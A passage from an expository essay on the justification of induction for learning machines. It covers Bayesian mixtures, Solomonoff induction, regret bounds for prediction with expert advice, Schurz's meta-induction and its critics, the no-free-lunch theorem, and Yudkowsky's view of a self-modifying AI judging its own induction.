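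Under this bound, adding an unlikely rule to a mixture can increase its loss only slightly. Suppose a designer gives Laplace's rule a weight of 1,023/1,024 and the remaining 1/1,024 to a rule that predicts alternating symbols. The alternating rule assigns a probability of 1/2 to the first symbol and 0.9 to a change of symbol at each later step. On the first hundred symbols of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, Laplace's rule alone loses about 103 bits. The alternating rule loses about 16, so the mixture loses at most about 26. On sequences that Laplace's rule predicts better, the mixture loses at most about 0.0014 bits more than Laplace's rule alone.

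The mixture is still a program, so some other sequence defeats it. If the two rules have equal weight, that sequence begins 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The designer could add a third rule that predicts this sequence, but another sequence would defeat the enlarged mixture.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, distinguishes two desirable properties of a mixture. A mixture is *reliable* for a class of sources if its forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever one of those sources generates the data. This convergence happens with probability 1 for every source among the mixture's members. A mixture is *optimal* for a pool of predictors if it does about as well as each of them on any data, which the loss bound guarantees. Sterkenburg compares optimality to Reichenbach's defence of the straight rule, because in both cases the method is meant to succeed wherever some method does. However,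 an optimal mixture may predict poorly if every predictor in the pool does.

### A prior over priors is a prior

For forecasting, the two apparent levels of a mixture, predictors at the object level and their weights at the meta level, reduce to one. In the earlier urn example, nine draws yielded 3 red and 6 white balls, after which the Laplacean gave red a probability of 4/11 and the fixed-stock reasoner gave it 7/11. Someone who had beforehand thought the two equally likely to be right would have started with a weight of 0.5 on each. The Laplacean's prior gives the observed order of draws a probability of 0.00119, and the fixed-stock prior gives it 0.00179. The weights therefore move to 0.4 and 0.6, and the forecast for red is 0.4 × 4/11 + 0.6 × 7/11, or about 0.53.

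Now suppose someone else has never thought about either reasoner and has only a single table of probabilities for sequences of draws, where each entry happens to be the average of the two reasoners' entries. The entry for the nine observed draws is 0.001488, and the entry for the same draws followed by a red ball is 0.000785. Dividing the second number by the first also gives about 0.53.

The two will agree after any other sequence of draws, and adding more levels makes no difference. Suppose a top-level prior gives weight v_j to lower-level prior j, which gives weight w_ji to predictor i. A one-level mixture that gives predictor i the weight Σ_j v_j w_ji then makes the same forecasts.

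For a reasoner who averages and conditionalizes at every level, induction about induction is ordinary induction over a larger set of hypotheses. Skyrms, by contrast, gave each level a separate rule. The initial weighting at the top stays fixed and plays the role of Reichenbach's blind posit. The current weights can change almost completely as data arrive, but the initial weighting determines how. For example, a predictor that starts with zero weight stays at zero, however well it would have done.

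The levels can still matter to an engineer, because both this equivalence and the loss bound depend on averaging. A program that replaces its old rule with the one that has the best record so far is no longer averaging, so this proof doesn't limit its losses if the record was misleading.

### Solomonoff's universal mixture

Ray Solomonoff wanted a mixture that contained every rule a computer could follow. He passed around a manuscript, *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), at the Dartmouth summer workshop on artificial intelligence, and in 1964 he published a full theory, now known as Solomonoff induction.

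Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, defines the probability of a sequence by imagining a universal computer, one that can run any program, with random bits as its input. The probability of x is the chance that the output begins with x. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

P_M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of s),

where the sum covers every program s that makes the machine M print x and would stop doing so if it lost its last bit. If one 3-bit program and two 5-bit programs print x, and no others do, then x has probability 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. Sequences with short descriptions get high probabilities, which many people take as a formal version of Occam's razor.

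The same probabilities come from a mixture that weights each predictor by the chance that random bits spell out its description. A predictor that takes k bits to describe has a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so the mixture loses at most about k bits more than that predictor does. Solomonoff proved a similar result for squared error. If a process that takes k bits to describe generates the data, the expected sum of the squared differences between his probabilities and the true ones is at most ½ k ln 2, or about 0.35k. For a 100-bit process, the expected sum is at most about 35 over an infinite sequence, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that this solves the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.

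But no computer can calculate these probabilities. Calculating P_M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x. Some programs run forever without printing it, and no general method can tell these apart from programs that just need more time. Adding up the probabilities of the programs found so far gives a figure that rises towards P_M(x), but nobody can tell how far below it the figure still is.

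Solomonoff thought completeness was worth giving up computability for. He gave his own version of the diagonal argument to show that every computable system fails badly on some sequences, and concluded that only an incomputable system can be complete. In practice, he said, one can approximate his probabilities. He thought two approximations could be compared without knowing how far either is from the exact values, just as a travelling salesman can tell which of two routes is shorter without knowing how far either is from the best.

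The probabilities also depend on the choice of M. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, so changing machines lengthens descriptions by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. If the translation takes 1,000 bits, the loss bound loosens by 1,000 bits, which equals the loss from a thousand forecasts of 1/2. Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the machine is the theory's only parameter, and that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice. This long-run guarantee is of little help to an AI that has to act in the short run.

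Choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior. Solomonoff saw this choice as a way to build in what the designer already knows, and compared it to the expectations an infant is born with, such as that there will be air to breathe. In *Gigamachine* (2017), a design for a learner of Solomonoff's type, Özkural recommends a machine with as many suitable built-in operations as possible, since the system would take a long time to discover them.

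### Putnam's argument returns

Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable sequence, so Sterkenburg asks whether it avoids Putnam's argument. A mixture of all computable predictors, the obvious candidate for a universal method, does not avoid it. It predicts about as well as every program in its pool, but the diagonal argument shows that it cannot be a program itself. This is because no program can list all the computable predictors and nothing else, since it would have to leave out the programs that sometimes run for ever without giving a forecast.

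Around 1970, the mathematician Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's theory rigorous by including programs that may never finish. A computer can list all programs if it doesn't have to check whether they finish. Including programs that don't finish also blocks the usual diagonal argument, which defines a new function by adding 1 to the output of the nth program on input n. If the nth program never gives an output, there is nothing to add 1 to. But some probability is lost whenever a program stops producing output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call a function that assigns probabilities this way a *semi-measure*. Levin's class contains every semi-measure that a computer can approach from below, and a universal mixture over the class is also in the class.

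Sterkenburg points out that this applies only to the probabilities of whole sequences, although it seems to describe a method that is as good as all the others in its class. The forecast for the next symbol is one of these probabilities divided by another, and when the estimates of both are rising, their ratio can go up or down. A computer can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right forecast, but a later estimate need not be better than an earlier one.

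He proves by contradiction that no computer can do better. If a computer could approach the forecasts from below, it could write 1s until its estimate for another 1 rose above 1/2, write a 0, and repeat this forever. The estimate would always rise above 1/2 eventually, because the mixture learns every computable sequence, including any that ends in an unbroken run of 1s. The resulting sequence would also be computable, so the mixture should learn it, but the mixture would give a probability below 1/2 to each of its infinitely many 0s.

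One could widen the pool again to include every method whose forecasts a computer can reach in the limit. Sterkenburg replies that Putnam's original argument then applies to computers equipped with an imaginary device that tells which programs halt, and that it applies again at every higher level. He concludes that no universal prediction method exists.

A working system would have to stop approximating at some point and make a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole system is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth uses this to argue that defenders cannot rely on both of their common replies to critics. One reply is that approximations overcome the incomputability, and the other is that the choice of machine doesn't matter because the forecasts of different machines converge. The replies conflict because two computable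 approximations need not converge. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some machine and some limit on computing time. On his view, the advice to approximate Solomonoff amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. It does not tell a designer how to weight them, and the weighting matters more over any realistic amount of data.

### Learning a prior from related problems

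An AI can sometimes learn from earlier problems how to weight its hypotheses on a new one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Several bags of marbles come from the same stack, and each bag examined so far has held marbles of only one colour. If the first marble from a new bag is white, we can reasonably expect the rest to be white too, even if no earlier bag was white. Goodman called the belief that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour an *overhypothesis*. It supports the hypothesis that all the marbles in the new bag are white, although it isn't about any particular colour.

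In 2007, the psychologists Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum described this kind of learning with a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, in which a prior at one level governs the priors at the level below. Carnap's lambda rules can illustrate this, since a small λ suits nearly uniform bags and a large λ suits mixed ones.

Suppose a reasoner thinks that λ = 0.2 and λ = 20 are equally probable and that all the bags share the same λ. After one white marble from a new bag, the λ = 0.2 rule gives a probability of 0.92 that the next marble is white and the λ = 20 rule gives 0.52, so the reasoner's forecast is 0.72. The reasoner then draws four marbles from each of three other bags. If the four marbles from each bag are all the same colour, each bag multiplies the odds in favour of λ = 0.2 by 5.2. Together the three bags raise its probability to 0.993, and the forecast for the new bag rises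 to 0.91. If each bag had instead given two marbles of each colour, the forecast would have fallen to 0.52.

In either case, the reasoner has seen only one marble from the new bag, so the difference comes entirely from the other bags. Spielman showed that self-evaluation could not determine a value of λ, but a reasoner who is unsure of λ can learn it from other bags. Someone who is certain that λ = 1,000 will keep that value however many bags they open.

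Because the levels collapse, this reasoner also has a single prior over all the bags. The data have changed the weights of the two values of λ, but not the assumptions that these are the only possible values and that the bags are alike. If the new bag came from another stack, learning from the three uniform bags could make the forecast worse.

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), the computer scientist Jonathan Baxter proved that even a learner that is not Bayesian can acquire a prior in this way. His learner has to choose a *hypothesis class*, the set of models it can search. A class that is too small may not contain a good model, and with one that is too large, the learner may need far too many examples to find a good model. Baxter assumed that learning tasks come at random from a fixed *environment* of related tasks. The learner tries several hypothesis classes on several tasks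 and picks one that does well on most of them. He proved that, under certain restrictions on the candidate classes, a class that does well on enough training tasks will probably do well on new tasks from the same environment.

Baxter's example was handwriting. Recognising an A and recognising a B are different tasks, but the same program can prepare the images for every character. Baxter explains in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* that a single task is not enough, because the best class for one task contains only that task's solution.

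The number of tasks needed grows slowly with the number of candidate hypothesis classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and the learner can measure each class's error on a given task exactly, on a scale from 0 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 530 random tasks are enough to estimate every class's average error to within 0.1, with at least 95 per cent probability. With a million classes, 876 tasks are enough.

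In practice the learner can measure error only from examples, and learning several tasks together helps here too. Baxter's *Learning Model Bias*, a paper from the 1990s, showed that for suitable environments the number of examples needed per task is at most proportional to a + b/n when the learner learns n tasks together. Roughly, b is the number of examples needed to find what the tasks have in common, which is divided among them, and a is the number each task needs after that. If a = 50, b = 10,000 and the constant of proportionality is 1, a single task needs at most 10,050 examples, while a hundred tasks need at most 150 each.

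The theorem applies only to new tasks from the same environment as the old ones, so it gives no guarantee for an AI that moves from reading handwriting to trading shares. The learner also does not revise its list of hypothesis classes or the way it compares them.

### A machine that works on its own updating

Solomonoff planned a machine that would learn from one problem how to solve the next, and would eventually work on its own method of learning. One way to carry knowledge forward is to replace the universal machine M with a new machine M′ after each problem. M′ gives the next problem the probabilities it would have had under M if the two problems had been taken together. Using the exact M′ is equivalent to keeping M and conditionalizing, so it changes the program but not its forecasts. But Solomonoff noted that finding the exact M′ takes a very long time, so a real system would approximate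 it, and its forecasts could then get better or worse.

Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* outlines the design he presented in papers from 1989 and 2002. The machine starts with a few problem-solving techniques and a probability distribution that estimates which of them will work best on a given problem. Its trainers give it increasingly difficult problems. After each one, an update algorithm changes the techniques and the distribution based on what worked.

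The distribution controls how long the machine searches. Levin's search procedure sets a time limit T and gives each candidate program a share of T in proportion to its probability. If none of them solves the problem, it doubles T and starts again. If a program that solves the problem takes t seconds to test and has probability p, the procedure finds it within about 2t/p seconds. In one of Solomonoff's examples, the right program takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which makes t/p more than 300 years. If the machine has learned enough from earlier solutions to halve the length of the program's description, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and t/p falls to 100 seconds.

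By 2002, Solomonoff had found a way to state the updating task as an inductive problem like those the machine was already meant to solve. He wrote that the designers could "simply ask the system to update itself as one of its regular problems". In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he left this to a second phase of the project, in which the machine would seek the best solution to a problem within a time limit. These problems would include improving its own probability distribution and planning routes for salesmen.

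At that stage the machine would be revising much of its learning rule, but people would still have chosen the training problems and the score it used to judge solutions. A bad update could also delay its own repair. If the update made the program that would fix it a million times less probable, the machine would take about a million times longer to find that program. Solomonoff was still working mainly on training problems in elementary algebra. He expected that trainers would sometimes have to resort to what he called brain surgery, writing functions directly into the machine when it could not learn them.

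## Rules that follow the best record: expert advice and meta-induction, from 1989

A designer who does not know which learning rule will suit an AI can give it several and have it rely most on those that have predicted best. In 1989 the computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth presented an algorithm that does this, and Vladimir Vovk published a more general one in 1990. Their field, *prediction with expert advice*, has produced theorems that hold for every possible sequence of events, even one that an opponent picks to make the algorithm fail. Since 2008, Schurz has argued that these theorems lead to an answer to Hume's question about what justifies induction.

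### The prediction game

A forecaster has access to N methods. In each round, every method gives a forecast between 0 and 1, and the forecaster combines these into its own. The outcome is then revealed, and the forecaster and each method receive a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, so that a forecast of 0.7 loses 0.3 if the outcome is 1 and 0.7 if it is 0. The forecaster does not need to know how the methods work. One could be Laplace's rule, another a neural network and another an astrologer. The forecaster's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the method that did best over those rounds.

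An obvious strategy, which Schurz calls *imitate-the-best*, is to copy whichever method has the lowest loss so far. Suppose one method always forecasts 1, another always forecasts 0, and the forecaster copies the first whenever they are tied. If the outcomes keep alternating 0, 1, 0, 1, the forecaster is wrong every time. It first forecasts 1, and the outcome is 0. The method that forecasts 0 is now ahead, so the forecaster copies it, and the outcome is 1. The methods are then tied again, and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds, imitate-the-best has a loss of 100, while each of the methods it copied has a loss of 50.

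In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg explains that imitating the method with the best record often works well if that method rarely changes, but that no strategy is safe if it must answer exactly 0 or 1. An opponent who knows the strategy can make every answer wrong, while either always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 must be right at least half the time. A forecaster can protect itself by hedging if it is allowed to predict numbers between 0 and 1.

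### Exponential weights

The standard way to hedge is this:

1. Give every method a weight of 1.
2. Announce the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × its loss).
4. Go back to step 2.

η is the learning rate. At η = 0 the weights never change, and with a very large η the forecaster in effect imitates whichever method has the best record so far. In the game above, with η = 0.24, the first forecast is 0.5 and loses 0.5. The method that said 1 now has a weight of 0.79, so the next forecast is 0.79/1.79 = 0.44, which loses 0.56 when the outcome is 1. The weights are then equal again. Over 100 rounds the forecaster loses about 53, compared with 50 for each method.

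To prove a bound that holds for every possible sequence, one tracks the sum of the weights, W, which starts at N. Let L be the forecaster's total loss after T rounds and L_best the total loss of the best method. The best method's final weight is e^(−η L_best), so the final W is at least that large.

W also has an upper limit. Consider a round in which method i holds a share p_i of the total weight and loses ℓ_i. The update multiplies W by Σ p_i e^(−ηℓ_i). A lemma of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding says that, for losses between 0 and 1,

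Σ p_i e^(−ηℓ_i) ≤ e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m = Σ p_i ℓ_i.

The forecaster's own loss is at most m if the loss function is *convex*, which means that an average of forecasts never loses more than the average of their losses. Distance and squared error are both convex. So after T rounds,

e^(−η L_best) ≤ W ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L_best ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The term (ln N)/η is the cost of learning slowly, and ηT/8 is the cost of reacting too strongly to each round. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

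regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With ten methods, the average regret per round is at most 0.034 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0034 after 100,000. The number of methods matters much less than the number of rounds. With a million methods instead of ten, the average regret after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.083.

The proof holds whether the outcomes come from a law of nature, coin tosses or an opponent who reads the weights first. It does assume that the forecaster knows T in advance, because η depends on T. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, avoids this assumption with a learning rate that falls over the rounds. His upper bound on the average regret is 1.77√(ln N / T), or 0.085 for ten methods after 1,000 rounds.

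Some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin and ten methods guess 0 or 1 at random. Over 1,000 rounds, the forecaster's expected loss is 500 whatever it announces. Each method's expected loss is also 500, but the luckiest of the ten will typically lose only about 476, so the forecaster's regret is about 24. Sterkenburg reports that, for convex losses in general, no strategy can guarantee an average regret that shrinks faster than √(ln N / T).

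Some loss functions allow tighter bounds on regret. With log loss, measured in natural logarithms, and η = 1, the algorithm is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, so the mixture's loss bound applies and total regret is at most ln N. Vovk's algorithm gives a similar guarantee for squared error. For yes-or-no events, its total regret never exceeds ½ ln N, however many rounds there are. With ten methods, that limit is about 1.15.

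### Schurz's argument

Reichenbach's pragmatic defence of the straight rule failed because a clairvoyant might predict well in a world too irregular for that rule. Schurz gives the same kind of defence for induction about methods instead of events. *Meta-induction* weights the predictions of available methods by their past success, so a meta-inductivist will come to rely on a clairvoyant who predicts well.

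His justification has a mathematical part and an empirical part. The mathematical part is the regret bound, which shows that meta-induction is *optimal* among accessible methods. A method is accessible if the forecaster can see its predictions and its record, even without understanding it. Putnam's diagonal argument still applies to any computable version of meta-induction, but it is a weaker objection here. Suppose a sequence makes a forecaster with ten methods lose at least 0.5 in each of 100,000 rounds. The regret bound then implies that the best of the ten lost at least 0.4966 per round on average.

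For the empirical part, Schurz appeals to the record of object-level induction. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, quotes his claim that in many fields some inductive method has done significantly better than every non-inductive one, and that in no field has the opposite happened. Meta-induction therefore favours object-level induction. Schurz holds that this is not circular, because a theorem justifies trusting the record, not the record itself.

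The regret bound gives meta-induction an advantage over Black's self-supporting rule, because an anti-inductive reasoner could copy Black's argument but has no equivalent bound. If one method is always right and another always wrong, a forecaster that gives most weight to the method with the worse record will lose nearly 1 a round, and its regret will grow for as long as the game lasts.

The argument for meta-induction depends on how fast it converges. Sterkenburg points out that a strategy could make arbitrary forecasts for a million rounds, then switch to meta-induction and still match the best method in the long run. Reichenbach's defence of the straight rule had the same weakness. Most of these strategies are ruled out if there is a limit, after every round, on how far a strategy can fall behind the best method.

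Schurz has also simulated prediction games on a computer. The hardest opponents are deceivers, which start predicting badly as soon as the forecaster copies them. They can reduce the success rate of imitate-the-best to zero, but they cannot do this to a weighted average without ruining their own records. Schurz's early papers used a simpler scheme that weights each method by how far it is ahead of the forecaster and ignores methods that are behind. Sterkenburg gives its guarantee as an average regret of at most √(N/T), or 0.1 for ten methods after 1,000 rounds. Schurz and the philosopher Paul Thorn nevertheless found that these linear weights do slightly better than exponential weights in the short run on regular sequences, and worse on irregular ones, so the scheme with the best guarantee need not be the best for a particular environment.

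### Which methods to admit

Since the guarantee compares the forecaster only with methods in the pool, critics have asked what the pool should contain. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that an infinite pool need not have an optimal strategy. A similar problem arises in a finite pool if a game lasts T rounds and the pool contains one method for each of the 2^T possible sequences of outcomes. One of these methods will be right every time, but before each round, half of the methods with perfect records predict 0 and half predict 1, so the forecaster cannot tell which to follow. The bound on average regret is useless here because ln N grows in proportion to T, which keeps the bound at 0.59 however long the game lasts.

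Schurz answered Arnold that people can only consider finitely many methods. But people also keep inventing new ones, and Sterkenburg (2022), in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz therefore needs a kind of optimality that holds for an expanding pool of methods. Schurz's answer is a theorem that extends the guarantee to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. A pool that gained one method a round would have 100,000 methods after 100,000 rounds, and for a fixed pool of that size the limit on average regret is still below 0.008. One way to score a new method for the rounds it missed is to assign it the forecaster's own losses, so that regret towards it starts from the round in which it joined.

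Even a small pool can contain methods that are impossible to distinguish by their records. Following an idea of Goodman's, one can define a method that agrees with ordinary induction until some future date and then predicts the opposite. Until that date, the two have identical records, so any weighting by success treats them alike.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji saw a tension between meta-induction and actual practice, because people do not ordinarily average the forecasts of competing methods. He also said that the existence of these Goodman methods makes it doubtful that the record favours ordinary induction. Schurz replied that people do weigh one expert against another, as when two doctors disagree, and that scientists do something similar when they combine studies in a meta-analysis.

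Shogenji suggested admitting all the Goodman methods. Among those that switch only once, just one will switch in the next round, so the rest will vote with induction. But Schurz pointed out that if methods can switch any number of times, equal numbers of them will predict each outcome. He proposed keeping records only for the ordinary methods from which the switching ones are built. With a suitable weighting scheme, these records are enough to do about as well as any schedule of switches, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

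For example, suppose there are ten learning rules and 100,000 rounds. About 10⁵⁴ schedules change rule at most ten times. The natural logarithm of that number is only 124, so the bound on average regret relative to the best of these schedules is 0.025 a round. An AI can therefore do nearly as well, on average, as the best sequence of at most ten revisions chosen in hindsight.

This does not determine what to predict next, which is Bakshi's objection. He argues that at any time the record supports induction and its Goodman twins equally, so it cannot justify following induction even now. Schurz has also proposed excluding the Goodman twins because they are more complex. Bakshi replies that this assumes the world will not behave as the twins predict, which is itself an inductive assumption.

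Bakshi is right about the next forecast, but his objection does not affect the regret bound. Suppose induction and one Goodman twin start with equal weights, and induction predicts 1 for tomorrow while the twin predicts 0. The forecast will be 0.5. If the twin starts with a thousandth of the weight, the forecast will be 0.999. If the twin is then right, the regret bound still holds, with ln 1,000 in place of ln 2. The theorem limits how much a poor initial weighting can add to regret, but it gives no reason to prefer the weighting that favours induction.

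Bakshi also asks how to tell which methods are inductive. Schurz and Thorn suggested using John Norton's material theory of induction, which says that local background facts determine whether an inference is good. Bakshi thinks this conflicts with judging methods by their past success. When Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride would have the same crystalline form as barium chloride, a principle of crystallography supported the inference, but it had no better record than other methods. An AI that judged only by past scores would likewise give a well-founded new rule no credit until the rule had made some forecasts.

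### From the best record to the next prediction

The method with the best record may not determine the combined forecast. Suppose induction has 30 per cent of the weight and 70 other methods have 1 per cent each. If induction gives an event a probability of 0.9 and all the others give it 0.1, the combined forecast is 0.34. Sterkenburg concludes that Schurz needs the stronger empirical premise that science has done so much better than its competitors that it holds nearly all the weight. Even with this premise, he says, the argument only justifies following induction for now, because another method may do better later.

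Henderson went further and argued that the justification does not transfer to induction even for one prediction. Predicting by coin toss is not justified just because the toss happens to agree with a careful scientific forecast. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, accepts that the approximation condition she criticised is too strong to be plausible, but says his argument needs only a much weaker one. An AI that follows the weighted forecast has the regret guarantee whether or not this dispute is settled.

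The objection that induction is justified only for now came up again in Sterkenburg's reply to the philosopher Igor Douven. Douven had simulated the evolution of learners that use methods such as Carnap's lambda rules, and he explained the success of induction by social learning combined with evolution's tuning of the learning parameters. His explanation assumes that induction succeeds in general, including in the future, and Sterkenburg replied that meta-induction cannot justify this assumption.

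Schurz separates two versions of the objection. If "for now" means relative to present evidence, he accepts the objection, since new evidence can also overturn any scientific theory. If "for now" means that the argument covers only the next event, he regards the objection as a real challenge. He responds by testing whether the meta-inductivist's probabilities are approximately *exchangeable*, meaning they depend on how often an event has occurred but not on the order of the observations.

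The test requires many prediction games, including some about the distant future. Nobody can wait for those results, so Schurz allows "predictions" of past events that played no part in designing the methods. Ancient temperatures, which scientists can estimate from the oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice, are one example. The pool must contain both a basic inductive rule, such as the straight rule, and methods that always give one outcome a high probability. Suppose the probability of an event will jump from 0.1 to 0.9 in fifty rounds' time. The straight rule will do well in games about the near future and badly in games about later events, where the method that always gives the event a high probability will beat it. The combined probabilities will then fail the test.

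Schurz supports the test by calculating how quickly the straight rule should outweigh a worse method. In his example, an event has a probability of 0.7 and the pool contains a hundred methods. One of them is wrong about the probability by 0.2 in 40 per cent of rounds and otherwise copies the straight rule. Schurz calculates that after 1,000 rounds the straight rule's expected weight will be at least 11,638 times as large. But his formula contains an algebraic error. Being wrong by 0.2 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared loss, and he used 0.124. With the correct figure, the ratio is only about 19 after 1,000 rounds and about 16,000 after 10,000. The straight rule still comes to dominate, but it takes roughly ten times as many rounds as Schurz's example suggests.

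Schurz concludes that if the probabilities pass the test in many different games, we may believe the regularity will hold over the time spans tested, but he does not extend this to the infinite future. He says that believing salt will always dissolve in water requires an inference to the best explanation, such as a law of nature, and meta-induction alone cannot justify that.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

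In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*. They show that if one averages over all possible worlds equally, every method of learning from data has the same expected error on events outside that data. Choosing the method with the best record is then no better, on average, than choosing the one with the worst.

An example with three yes-or-no events shows why. There are eight possible sequences of outcomes. For each way the first two events can turn out, the third is yes in one sequence and no in another. Any rule for guessing the third event is therefore right in exactly four of the eight sequences, even if it copies whichever method has made the most mistakes.

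Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that averaging over all sequences equally assumes a uniform prior over them, the one that makes learning impossible. Wolpert answered that one can average over all priors instead of assuming a uniform one. But if the average treats every prior over whole sequences equally, by symmetry every sequence again gets the same probability. The Laplacean avoids this result by averaging only over urns, each with a fixed proportion of red balls. Wolpert also accused Schurz of favouring the Laplacean's prior. Schurz denies this and says meta-induction is not tied to any prior.

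The no-free-lunch theorem does not contradict the regret bound. In the example of ten methods guessing coin tosses, meta-induction stays within the bound but gains nothing by following the leader, whose good record is luck. Schurz argues that the uniform prior gives zero probability to all worlds in which meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it dominates. These include the worlds where intelligent prediction has any chance of success, and he thinks one should not rule them out in advance. That is a good reason to reject the uniform prior, but it does not show that the actual world is regular. Schurz's optimality proof does not assume regularity, but an AI would need some evidence of it to expect that switching to the rule with the best record will make its predictions more accurate.

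### A program that chooses its own learning rule

Suppose a program uses exponential weights to choose among ten learning rules. It can shift almost all of its weight from one rule to another, but the weighting scheme, the score and the pool of rules stay as the designer set them.

The designer can loosen some of these restrictions. Schurz allows the pool to contain other meta-level methods, which avoids an infinite series of levels. The ten competitors could be weighting schemes with different learning rates, and over 1,000 rounds the program's total loss would exceed that of the best scheme by at most 34. The scheme that weights these ten would still be fixed. The designer could also let the program add rules to the pool, as long as it didn't add them too fast. But the program couldn't be allowed to change the scoring rule, because if it gave every forecast a perfect score, it would never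 change its weights again.

The bound also assumes that the program can average its rules' forecasts. If it has to install a single rule, it can choose one at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The same bound then applies to its expected loss. According to Sterkenburg, Schurz objects that this guarantee assumes the events don't depend on the random choice. Schurz prefers a group of meta-inductivists whose separate yes-or-no predictions approximate the weighted average.

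Checking the unused rules also takes computing power, because the program has to run all ten in every round to score them. If it runs only the installed rule in each round, it has to install rules with poor records now and then in case they have improved. Computer scientists call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine. A standard algorithm for it, Exp3, has an expected regret of at most √(2TN ln N) when the outcomes do not depend on the program's choices. For ten rules, that limit is 0.21 a round after 1,000 rounds, about six times the limit for a program that can score every rule.

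The more serious difficulty is that the program's choice of rule can affect the events it predicts. Suppose the program manages a server that fails every day under full load but never under a reduced load. A cautious rule always assigns failure a probability of 0.9, and a relaxed rule assigns it 0.1. The program reduces the load whenever the combined probability of failure is at least 0.5.

On the first day the rules have equal weight and the forecast is 0.5, so the program reduces the load and the server keeps running. The cautious rule loses 0.9 and the relaxed rule 0.1. The second day's forecast is therefore below 0.5, so the program leaves the load alone, and the server fails. The cautious rule loses 0.1 and the relaxed rule 0.9, which makes the weights equal again. After 100 days the server has failed 50 times, and each rule has lost 50. With η = 0.24 the program has lost about 52, so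 its regret is only about 2.

If the program had followed the cautious rule throughout, the server would never have failed. But the cautious rule would have lost 90, because each warning would have prevented the failure it predicted. The regret bound still holds here, but it compares the rules on the events that happened. It does not show what would have happened if the program had followed one rule from the start, which an agent needs to know when choosing a successor.

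Some computer scientists have redefined regret to make that comparison, calling it *policy regret*, but no algorithm can keep policy regret small in every environment. Suppose one of two rules, once installed, will permanently delete the data that all later forecasts need, and the program has no evidence about which rule it is. The program may try the destructive rule first, and reweighting the rules afterwards will not restore the data. To avoid this, the program would have to predict what each rule would do before it had any record of the results.

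## An AI that judges its own induction by expected results, from 2008

A program with no record of how a new learning rule performs can still use its present beliefs to estimate how well the rule would do. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed that a self-modifying AI should judge its own induction in this way. In the second of his two essays on the subject, *My Kind of Reflection*, he explains that his ideas came from trying to design such an AI. When he wrote about using induction to license induction, he was thinking of an inductive AI deciding whether to rewrite the part of itself that performs induction. He argued that anyone who would not want the AI to delete that part should not hold a philosophy that calls induction unjustifiable.

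### Occam's razor as an ordinary question

Yudkowsky's main example is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are more likely to be true. In the first essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he approaches the question of whether to trust it like any other deep question. He asks how well a particular version of the razor has worked in practice, what support probability theory gives it, and whether the universe looks like one in which it would work. He examines his own brain in the same way. He has reason to doubt it because natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, but he can give it some trust because selection would have quickly eliminated brains that expected every pattern to reverse.

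Each of these inquiries relies on the razor or the brain that it examines. Yudkowsky accepts this because he sees no better tool. He cites the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes's principle that one should always use all the information one has. An AI with good evidence that induction works would discard that evidence if it stopped using induction to evaluate induction. Yudkowsky therefore suspects that a correctly built AI would need no special procedure for examining itself. It would treat its own transistors like any others and predict the effects of changing its code as it predicts the effects of changing anything else.

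Examining a principle this way can change it. People who started with an intuitive version of Occam's razor, for example, ended up with a mathematical one. To most people, Thor sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. After learning more about how the universe works, scientists concluded that the equations are simpler in the sense that they take less information to specify.

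Such an AI compares the results it expects from its current code with those it expects from possible replacements, and stops changing its code when no replacement looks better. It becomes reflectively consistent only as a by-product of this.

Yudkowsky also distinguished between asking whether induction works and asking why it works. An AI deciding what probability to give the next observation is asking whether induction works, and he thought it could legitimately use induction to answer. Asking why induction works means asking why the universe is regular, and "because induction works" would be a circular answer. He regarded that regularity as still a mystery, but an AI can decide whether to keep its inductive code without solving it. Hume asked a third question, which was what justifies induction.

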